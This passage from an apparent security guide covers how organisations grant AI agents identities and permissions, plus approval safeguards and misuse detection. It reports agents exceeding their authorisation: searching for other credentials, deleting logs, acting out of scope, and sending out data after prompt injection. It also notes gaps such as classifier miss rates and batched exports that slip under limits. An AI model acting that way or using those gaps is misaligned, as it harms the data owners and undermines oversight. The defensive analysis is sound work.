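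Letting an agent inherit an employee's access is quickest to arrange, but the agent also inherits any mistake in the employee's permissions, such as the overly broad role at AWS.

A shared service account keeps an agent running while its builder is on holiday, which suits jobs like a nightly report. But the account needs every permission that any of its agents needs, so if one agent reads payroll and another edits contracts, each can do both. If a contract is deleted, the log doesn't show which agent deleted it or who asked it to. Administrators also have a reason to delay changing the key, because every agent stops until it has the new one.

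Many organisations use several arrangements at once. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36% gave agents a dedicated identity. These figures come from a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write it.

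The answers add up to well over 100%, so they count organisations that use each arrangement for at least some agents, not the share of agents that use it. The data therefore do not support the press release's heading, "Most AI agents borrow identities". Its finding that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's is more relevant here, since borrowed accounts would make the two hard to tell apart.

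### Delegated access, step by step

OAuth is the family of standards behind the sales analyst's "allow" button. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it so that a program can swap one token for another. Suppose the analyst now asks an agent to list customers whose contracts have lapsed. The task involves reading two data stores, customers and contracts, on the company's data platform.

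1. The analyst signs in. The company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, creates one that represents the analyst. It can include an entry called "may_act", which lists the agent as allowed to act for the analyst.
2. The agent's software asks the server for a new token. It attaches the analyst's token, called the subject token, and one that represents the agent, called the actor token. The request also specifies where the agent will use the new token and what it wants to do there, which is the scope.
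3. The server checks both tokens against the company's rules. It can refuse the request or grant a narrower scope, in which case its reply must include the scope it granted.
4. The server issues the new token.
5. The agent's software presents that token with each request, and the data platform checks it before returning any data.
6. After 15 minutes the token stops working. If the task is unfinished, the software repeats the exchange.

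The token from step 4 might contain these entries.

| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The sales analyst | The person for whom the agent is acting |
| act | The renewals agent | The agent that is acting |
| aud | The data platform | The only system that should accept the token |
| scope | Read customers, read contracts | What the agent may do |
| exp | 10.15 am | When the token expires |

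The company chooses the token's 15-minute lifetime. Examples in the standard use one minute and one hour. The server can also issue a refresh token, which lets the software obtain further tokens when the analyst is no longer signed in, but it typically does not in an exchange like this one.

Several of these protections are optional, so a company can adopt token exchange and gain little from it. If the request leaves out the actor token, the result is what Jones and colleagues call impersonation: the data platform cannot distinguish the agent from the analyst. The token may still be narrow and short-lived, but only the analyst will appear in the log. Requesting a particular scope is also optional. In the standard's own example of delegation, the new token has the same scope as the user's, so the company needs its own rules to narrow it.

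A single token can also allow unintended combinations of permissions and systems. If the software requests permission to read and change data, and lists two systems, the token allows both actions in both systems. An agent that has to read contracts in one system and update customer records in another should therefore get a separate token for each.

The standard is less complete when one agent passes work to another. A token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but the receiving system must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says that common rules for preserving and checking the chain are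 lacking. Both are proposals. Until the industry agrees on something like them, a company that combines several vendors' agents should test whether the analyst's name is still recorded after each handover.

### The confused deputy

Giving an agent its own identity does little good if the agent has wide permissions. Suppose a company lets its payroll agent read every salary because the finance team needs that, and then invites all staff to ask it about their own pay. A junior employee who has no access to the chief executive's salary record asks the agent what the chief executive earns. The payroll database returns the figure because the request comes from the agent's account, which is allowed to read every salary.

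Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with wide permissions, and someone who lacks those permissions gets the program to use them on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent that installs security updates on company computers. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs.

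Prompt injection is another way to confuse a deputy. When an outsider's comment on the company's website leads the analyst's agent to send out the customer list, the outsider has used the analyst's permissions. Inherited access limits an agent to its user's permissions, which stops a colleague from borrowing those of a more powerful agent but does not stop the outsider.

The remedy is to give the agent only the permissions that appear on two lists:

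agent's permissions = what the user may do ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that a permission counts only if it is on both lists. The user's list stops the junior employee from reading the chief executive's salary, however the payroll agent is set up. The task's list stops the outsider from exporting customer records through an agent that only needs to tidy them. Neither list alone would prevent both. The agent should not be able to extend either list, and the Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends that organisations prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

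The system also has to apply the rule at each request. The agencies warn that if it checks permissions only when an agent starts, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

Even then, two harmless sources can be sensitive in combination. An employee may have permission to see travel bookings and meeting-room reservations, and an agent that reads both might work out that the company is negotiating a merger. The formula does not settle whether a user may see such a combined answer. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to decide this in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

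### An example with 40 data stores

Suppose the analyst can read 40 data stores and change 12 of them, and the lapsed-contracts task requires reading 2. Suppose also that the company's shared service account, which serves several departments, can read 150 stores and change 60.

| | Employee's account | Shared service account | Delegated permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the agent can read | 40 | 150 | 2 |
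| Stores it can change | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| Readable stores the task does not need | 38 | 148 | 0 |

When the agent uses the analyst's account, 95% of the stores it can read are irrelevant to the task. It could also damage 12 stores, even though the task requires no changes. Delegation removes both problems without making this task harder.

Suppose a new colleague, who is allowed to read customers but not contracts, gives the agent the same task. If the agent uses the shared account, it reads both stores and shows the colleague contracts they have no right to see. If it uses delegated permission, it can read only the customers, and the task fails, inconveniently but correctly, until somebody with authority grants the colleague access.

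A credential's lifetime also limits how long a thief can use it. If nobody notices the theft, a thief who copies a credential at a random point in its life can use a 90-day key for 45 days on average, and a 15-minute token for seven and a half minutes.

A 90-day key to the analyst's account exposes 40 stores for 90 days, or 3,600 store-days, while the delegated token exposes half a store-hour, a ratio of about 170,000 to one. That ratio exaggerates the token's benefit because harm does not grow steadily with time. A thief with the key might copy all 40 stores in the first hour and gain nothing from the remaining time.

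Short-lived credentials protect mainly against a thief who finds them later. They do little about an agent's own mistakes, which can happen before the credential expires, as with the deletion at PocketOS that took nine seconds. They are also a weak defence against an outsider who has hijacked the agent, because the agent's software can keep exchanging tokens while the analyst stays signed in. In both cases, the credential's narrow scope provides most of the protection.

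### Keys in files the agent can read

A token that limits an agent to two stores offers little protection if the agent can open a file containing a key with broader access. In the example, a copy of the service account's key in a configuration file would let the agent read 150 stores instead of 2.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the concept paper's authors, warns that running an agent on an employee's own computer encourages people to store fixed credentials in local files.

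To reduce the risk, organisations can search for stray keys before they install an agent. The owner of any key they find should cancel it and issue a narrower one, because copies may survive in backups even after the file is deleted. Organisations can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that contains only the files for the task. NIST also recommends a technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a second secret held by the program that requested it, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

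The agent's own credentials need protection too. Help Net Security reports that 81% of respondents in the Aembit-funded survey agreed that a manipulated prompt could make an agent reveal credentials. The software around the model can hold the credentials and add them to each request, so that the model never receives them as text and cannot reveal them.

An agent may also ask its user for a password. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent request more information partway through a task, but the protocol's rules warn against using this feature for sensitive information. If an employee types in a password anyway, the agent goes from delegated access back to inherited access.

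### Removing access when an employee leaves

When a company dismisses someone, it needs to stop that person's agents within minutes, just as it cuts off the person's own access. The Akhter case showed the damage that a single overlooked connection can allow. An agent may run on a schedule or take instructions from a phone, so collecting the employee's laptop may not stop it.

If the agent uses the employee's account, disabling the account blocks new sign-ins but may not cancel existing tokens. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) compares two designs. In one, each application checks the user's session with a central server, so an administrator can end that session at once. In the other, the application accepts a signed token without that check. The second design handles heavy traffic better, but it gives administrators limited means to revoke a token before it expires.

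A shared service account requires more work, because the former employee may have copied the key. The company has to issue a new key and update every agent that used the old one.

With delegated permission, the authorisation server can refuse all further exchanges for that employee. But cancelling the employee's original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents have already obtained with it, because Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation. A 15-minute token could therefore outlast the job by up to 15 minutes. At the pace of the Akhter deletions, an agent could delete about 25 databases in that time. A company can use shorter tokens for its most important systems or have the system check with a central server at every request, as the Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends.

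The IT team can do all this faster if it looks up the employee's agents in the company's register before the meeting. As the meeting begins, the team can disable the employee's account, end open sessions, revoke sign-in grants and refresh tokens, stop scheduled agents and replace any shared keys. An agent with its own identity can then pass to a new owner, who delegates new permissions to it, but an agent that ran on the departed employee's account has to be set up again.

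*AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey by NewCore in which most companies could not revoke an agent's access in one step, partly because agents used borrowed identities or had no owner.

According to NHIMG, a publisher on software identities, Entro Security found that 91% of former employees' tokens remain active. Entro sells tools for managing such tokens, and an active token is not necessarily misused. Even a much lower rate would be a reason to check whether former employees' tokens still work.

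### Official guidance and how many follow it

The six agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). It recommends that organisations give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, keep a register of approved agents, and refuse access to any agent not on it. It also recommends giving agents only the permissions their tasks need, with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Tidying 40,000 customer records arguably isn't such a task. Many companies that follow the advice on identity are therefore probably ignoring the advice on which tasks to give agents.

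NIST's *Back to the Future* also calls for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. But NIST has so far published more questions than instructions. The February concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of those comments and still lists the project as soliciting more. The centre intends to produce a practical guide with worked examples.

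A second NIST project will adapt the US government's standard catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no draft for either. The title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Readers looking for the final guidance may need to search for "SI agents".

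No survey measures compliance with the joint guidance directly, but the Aembit-funded survey, which took place before the guidance appeared, gives a rough baseline. In that survey, 36% of organisations had dedicated identities for agents, only 22% of respondents said their organisations applied access rules to agents very consistently, and a third did not know how often agents' credentials changed. Respondents also seem to have overrated their own controls. While 57% had moderate or high confidence that agents' access was appropriately limited, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

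Other surveys had similar findings. A Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the identity vendor Strata found that 44% of respondents used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), from Okta, which also sells identity software, reports that fewer than half of the more than 300 security executives surveyed could say with confidence where their agents were, what they could access or what they had authority to do.

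The gap remains despite the guidance. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, the interfaces through which programs use each other, but that four in ten have yet to work out how those agents log in. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA. If the agents that acted out of scope had valid permission for what they did, their permissions were wider than their owners intended.

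### Do narrow permissions drive staff to workarounds?

Narrow permissions can make an agent less useful. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". For example, an analyst who wants to know why sales fell in March cannot list in advance the data stores that hold the answer, and an agent with access to only two of them may give a wrong explanation or none.

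Setting up the permissions also takes time. In the Aembit-funded survey, 43% of organisations needed between one and ten days of engineering to arrange authentication and credentials for a typical agent. At that rate, 100 agents would take between 100 and 1,000 days. Organisations then have to manage each agent identity. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 76% of organisations in a survey by the training institute SANS already had a growing number of non-human identities.

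Employees who find the approved route too slow can easily give the agent their own password instead. Moore (2026) reports in *'The risks of AI spread faster'* that workers are already doing this to make their jobs easier. The report comes from Dashlane, which sells password managers and surveyed 3,000 workers and 800 IT and security leaders in the US, the UK and France for *Misplaced Trust*. Convenience alone could explain the habit, though, and people may share passwords just as readily where their employer sets no limits on agents.

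Supporters of narrow permissions can reply that much office work is predictable. Listing lapsed contracts, for example, requires the same two stores every week. For open-ended questions, the company can let the agent read more stores but not change anything or send it outside. If the agent needs another store, its software can request a new token, which the server can grant automatically when the analyst already has access and the contents are not sensitive. A company can also reduce the engineering work by building delegation once into an approved platform instead of separately for each agent.

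NIST argues that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing credentials. The same surely applies to employees. A rule that is too strict can even leave agents with more access than a looser one. Suppose a company limits each analyst's agent to 2 stores, and a share w of analysts get around the limit by handing over passwords that open all 40. The average number of stores an agent can read is then:

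2 × (1 − w) + 40 × w = 2 + 38w

If one analyst in ten does this, agents can reach 5.8 stores on average, still far below the 40 that every agent would reach with inherited access. But suppose a limit of 10 stores would give analysts no reason to share passwords. The stricter limit of 2 would then expose more stores on average if more than about 21% of analysts bypassed it, since the average is 2 + 38w, where w is the share who do. These averages understate the risk of bypassing, because an agent with an analyst's password can also change data in 12 stores, and its actions can no longer be told apart from the analyst's in the log. A company with widespread password sharing may therefore be safer with a limit of 10 stores, unless one of the extra eight holds something as sensitive as payroll.

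## Deciding which actions need approval, and from whom

An agent with narrow permissions can still do harm. For example, an agent that tidies customer records needs permission to merge them, so it can merge the wrong ones. An organisation therefore has to decide which permitted actions need approval before the agent takes them, and who should give it.

### Four safeguards

A permission prompt stops a mistake or a planted instruction only if the user reads it and recognises the danger. The danger is often hard to recognise because most prompts show only a line of code, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out. A short command can look routine but run a script whose contents the prompt does not show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to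 105. In 80 of those, users had allowed every action in advance, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (a few reports involved both).

A classifier here is an AI model that reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic calls its version for Claude Code "auto mode", and OpenAI calls its version for Codex "Auto-review". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier compares an action with the user's request and a list of forbidden actions, then allows or blocks it. The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. Some actions skip this review, including reading files and editing them within the project folder. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop, among other things, an agent that hits a login error and starts searching for other credentials, which is how the PocketOS accident began.

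A sandbox limits what actions can affect rather than judging them, so routine work inside it needs no approval. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. But a sandbox does not protect the files inside it, and Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read. The company revised some of its own designs after failures involving network routes it had allowed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). A sandbox would also do little to protect the sales analyst's customer records, which are in a company database outside it.

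The fourth safeguard is approval by a second person, which means that somebody other than the user has to agree before the action runs.

| Safeguard | Agent's mistake or planted instruction | User who intends harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Stops it if the user notices | Does not stop it | Users approve without reading |
| Classifier | Stops most in tests | Stops only what company rules forbid | Misjudges what the user has authorised |
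| Sandbox | Confines the damage | Confines the agent, if the user cannot change the settings | Does not cover connected business systems |
| Second person | Stops it if that person notices | Stops it if that person notices and is honest | Slow, and also open to careless approval |

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which has the most data on permission prompts, reports that users approved 97% of them. Most prompts concern safe commands, and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. But in June, users started 25% of interactive sessions with prompts switched off. Those users had evidently decided that the prompts were not worth the interruption.

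Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Security specialists call this decline approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop examining new ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve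 from the start.

The study has other limits. The testers' own work was not at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on a live system. They did not know what the evaluation was about, but knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands. The company also sells Claude Code, which customers can leave running for longer if they don't have to answer approval prompts.

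People did better in an independent experiment, but they still approved many actions outside the agent's task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject each action approved 40% of these. They read plain descriptions instead of code, met an unwanted action every few prompts and finished in about 11 minutes. These conditions should have made the job easier than a day of real prompts. Some participants may also have approved an extra action, such as buying the lounge pass, because they wanted it.

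Being careful elsewhere does not seem to make developers much more careful with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who did not (43%), and heavier use of agents did not explain the difference. Warning staff about past problems may therefore do little to change how they answer prompts.

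### What a classifier misses

A classifier that replaces a tired person also makes errors. Anthropic published tests of auto mode when it launched the feature in March 2026.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company | Missed 5.7% |

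Improving one of the first two results tends to worsen the other. Anthropic runs the classifier in two stages, and the first is a quick check that leans towards blocking. On its own, this check missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, removed most of the false alarms but let more overeager actions through. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

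The August and March results together allow a rough comparison. Of 100 dangerous commands like those in the August study, about 86 would get past a person and 11 past the classifier. The classifier would also wrongly block about 40 of every 10,000 ordinary actions. Most of these blocks would cause little disruption, since the agent usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

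Routine approval prompts on top of a classifier appear to add almost nothing. In the August data, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and people caught just six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. People could add more if they focused on a few serious cases.

Users who have to rule on every blocked action may approve dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 ordinary actions and 10 dangerous ones. The classifier would block about 40 of the ordinary actions and nine of the dangerous ones, so about four out of five blocks would be false alarms, and users would soon learn to expect them. In one arm of Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer correctly referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

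According to Anthropic, the classifier usually recognises that an overeager action is dangerous but misjudges whether the user agreed to it. A user who says "clean up" may have meant a few old files or everything in the folder. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports far more misses when three products were tested on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and far fewer once the request stated what was allowed. The sales analyst can apply this without technical knowledge by writing "merge duplicates in the northern region only, and delete nothing" instead of "sort out the duplicates".

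OpenAI's results for its own classifier are similar. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it caught about 90% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the sessions. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they are a poor guide to how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

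Many employees will now encounter the classifier before they see an approval prompt. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which brings it to people who have never programmed. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

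### When the user is the danger

These results do not cover an employee who wants the harm to happen. Suppose the analyst who is leaving for a competitor tells the agent to send details of the 500 most valuable customers to a private address. When a permission prompt appears, the analyst clicks "yes". Better wording would not help, because the person approving the transfer is the one stealing the data.

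A classifier that checks actions against the user's request has nearly the same problem. It looks for a gap between what the user asked for and what the agent is doing, and there is no gap when a dishonest employee asks for the harmful action. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review takes account of the user's intent and approves nominally risky actions that the user explicitly requests. *Ajar* (2026) reports that Claude Code's auto mode allowed every action the researchers presented when the instruction came from the user. This is partly deliberate, because most explicit requests are legitimate and a tool that kept refusing them would soon lose its users. Anthropic's 2.4% figure is therefore not evidence of protection against dishonest staff, since the comparison left out harm that users had explicitly asked for.

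The classifier can do more when it enforces the company's rules as well as the user's wishes. Anthropic lists sending code or secrets outside the company among the actions that auto mode should never approve, whoever asks, and administrators can prohibit others. Such a rule might stop the analyst's email, but it restricts only the agent, so the analyst can still leave auto mode or carry out the action by hand. The rule is also unlikely to stop a request for a list of expiring contracts, because it depends on the action looking wrong and that request looks ordinary.

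Companies can stop users from loosening some of these controls. In Codex, an employer's settings override the employee's, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI requires its employees' agents to work inside a sandbox and get approval before contacting unfamiliar websites.

A limit is most dependable when the system that holds the data enforces it. If the customer database blocks exports of more than 500 records without a second person's approval, the limit also covers scripts and the analyst's own browser.

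### Sorting actions by the damage they could do

A second person cannot approve every action, so a company has to choose which ones need approval. What matters most is how easily someone can undo an action and how many people or systems it affects. Anthropic combined these two properties in the 0–10 scale it used to grade harm. Overwriting a scratch file on one's own computer scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

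For an office, a simpler grid may be enough.

| | Affects only the user's work | Affects customers, colleagues or the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Draft a letter or edit a copy of a spreadsheet: no approval | Merge 2,000 duplicate records after a backup: the user approves the plan once |
| Hard to undo | Delete the only copy of a private working file: a prompt that states the effect | Delete the database, export the customer list or pay a new supplier: a second person, with a delay or separate backup where one would help |

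An action's place in the grid depends partly on the company's precautions. Merging 2,000 records is easy to undo if the company has yesterday's copy of the database, and very hard otherwise. As the PocketOS case showed, the copy helps only if the agent can't reach it. Once the company has such a copy and has tested it, it can let the agent merge records without a second person's approval.

A delay suits actions whose effect can wait. A company can hold a payment to a new supplier until the next morning, or keep deleted storage for 48 hours, as Railway now does. The agent can carry on in the meantime, and anyone who notices a problem can cancel the action. But the delay only helps if someone checks the action during that time, so the system should notify someone other than the person who started it.

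Backups and delays don't work well against disclosure. No backup can retrieve a customer list from a competitor, and a delay helps only if somebody checks the outgoing file. Large exports, changes that open private data to more people, and publication on the web are therefore the strongest candidates for a second person's approval. The same applies to changes to safeguards, such as switching off logs or deleting backups, because they can make later harm harder to notice or repair.

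Deciding on approval one action at a time leaves two gaps. First, an agent could export 40,000 customer records in 400 batches of 100 without ever exceeding a limit of 500 per export, so limits should apply to a running total. Second, an action can look harmless to an approver who doesn't know what happened earlier in the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads it to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv", and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approver would refuse only if they knew where the contents came from.

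Software can do some of the work of sorting actions by whether they need approval. OpenAI says Codex always requires approval for a call to a business tool that its maker has labelled destructive. This safeguard depends on makers labelling their tools honestly and completely. Yan had an AI model use tools' descriptions to sort them into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. A simulated ban on a category missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A person should therefore check the classification of any tool that can pay, publish or delete.

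### Choosing the second person

Half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, as AWS now does for access to production. Whether this helps depends on how carefully the second person looks:

share of dangerous actions that pass = share the user misses × share the second person misses

If two people must approve an action and both are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study, about 74% (0.86 × 0.86) of dangerous actions still pass, compared with 86% for one person. If each missed only 24%, about 6% would pass. These figures hold only if the two people's mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic, since each may count on the other to have checked.

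A user who intends harm will let every harmful action through, so the user's miss rate becomes 1 and the company's protection depends entirely on the second person's attention. That person should understand the data and be free to refuse. The manager responsible for the customer database might be suitable, but the analyst's own assistant would not. The approval should also apply only to the exact action under review. Otherwise, the analyst could get approval for a harmless file and then send a different one.

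Colleagues may not look closely at agents' work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that proposed software changes written partly by AI received fewer reviews and comments than purely human ones, and that teams accepted them faster. If a company adds a second approver without giving that person time to review the work, both approvers may approve it carelessly.

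### What approval costs, and the case for fewer checks

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280. The other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

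Hossain and colleagues timed 80 volunteers as they judged agents' requests, half of them unsafe, on four screens. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a screen that showed the original instruction, the exact action and its combined effect, they took 33 seconds and approved 24%. They also refused more legitimate requests, 14% compared with 8%. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing people the relevant facts, since a plain list of the same facts in time order brought the rate down to 33%. The study was too small to establish that the other screen's layout improved on the list.

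Reviewing 720 prompts would take more than three hours at 16 seconds each, and more than six and a half hours at 33 seconds each. If the company sent only the 20 most consequential actions to two people, and each person spent 33 seconds on each action, the reading would take 22 minutes in total. But if the second person took half an hour to answer each request, the agent would wait ten hours in total, unless it grouped the requests or worked on something else.

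Interruptions also reduce output. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed software changes). The true gain could be smaller, because keen users may have adopted auto mode first and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

The argument for fewer checks is that reviewers have limited attention and companies now waste most of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to human reviewers, and that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of the plans over taste more than safety, but the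 rejections show that they read them.

Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which reduced their prompts from 18 to about 11. They blocked fewer unwanted actions than participants who had to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. The session was probably too short for fatigue to matter, so the result does not rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a working day. It does suggest that rules are most useful when they decide in advance whether an action is allowed, as in "never publish customer data", rather than leaving the decision for later with "ask me first".

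It therefore makes sense to remove routine prompts first, through narrower permissions and a sandbox, and then spend the time saved on the few actions in the worst corner of the grid. OpenAI gives similar advice for its own classifier. If too many mundane actions need review, it recommends fixing the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them. A company can also use the method of Anthropic's study to test whether its approvers are paying attention. Once a month, it can send them a request they should refuse, set up so that approving it has no effect, and count how many approve it.

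## Detecting misuse in the records agents leave

Approval rules will not stop every harmful action, especially when the employee who approves the action intends harm. The company then has to find the misuse in its records. Most detection software looks for unusual behaviour, but agents often behave unusually while doing nothing wrong.

### Comparing an account with its past and its peers

Detection software learns each account's normal activity, called its baseline, and raises an alert when the account departs from it. It usually also compares the account with those of people in similar jobs. For example, it could flag a sales analyst who opens payroll files for the first time, or one who exports ten times as many customer records as other analysts.

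A common measure of how unusual a day is, the z-score, divides the departure from the average by the account's usual day-to-day variation:

z = (today's total − average total) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose an analyst opens about 200 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 50. Stealing 2,000 extra records would give a z-score of 40, which any detector would flag. If an agent then starts checking records for duplicates every night under the analyst's account, it might open about 10,000 a night, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The detector would at first raise alarms about this harmless work. Once its baseline included the agent's activity, the same theft would give a z-score of only 1 and go unnoticed.

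Agents can also distort other comparisons, because they work at night, open files faster than anyone could read them, and make the first few employees who adopt them look unusual beside colleagues who have not. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), even without agents, detectors produce far more false alarms than analysts can review, because telling misuse from unusual but legitimate work requires knowing the person's role, their current task and the data.

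Many systems therefore combine several weak signs before they raise an alert. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tests one that updates an account's risk, r, whenever a sign of weight w appears:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signs of weight 0.5 bring the risk to 0.75, above the alert level of 0.7. To stop common events from raising too many alerts, one version calculates each sign's weight by dividing its score by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times a day the rule fires. A night-time access rule with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if it fires once a day. If agents make it fire 200 times a day, the weight falls to 0.04. This reduces alerts about the agents, but it also means that a thief's night-time access adds almost nothing to the risk.

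Giving agents their own identities would help here, because the software could then learn one baseline for the analyst and another for the agent.

### One export in four records

Suppose that at 2.10 am an agent on the analyst's laptop uses its inherited access to export all 40,000 customer records, then uploads the file to an outside storage service.

| Record | What it might show | What it leaves open |
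|---|---|---|
| Sign-in log | The analyst signed in at 8.52 the previous morning; nothing at 2.10 am, because the session was still valid | Whether anyone was at the computer |
| Application log | The analyst's account exported 40,000 customers | Whether a person or an agent did it |
| Device log | The agent's program created a file and connected to the storage service | Why it did so |
| Agent's own record | The prompt, the material the agent read, and each tool call with its result | Who typed the prompt, and for what purpose |

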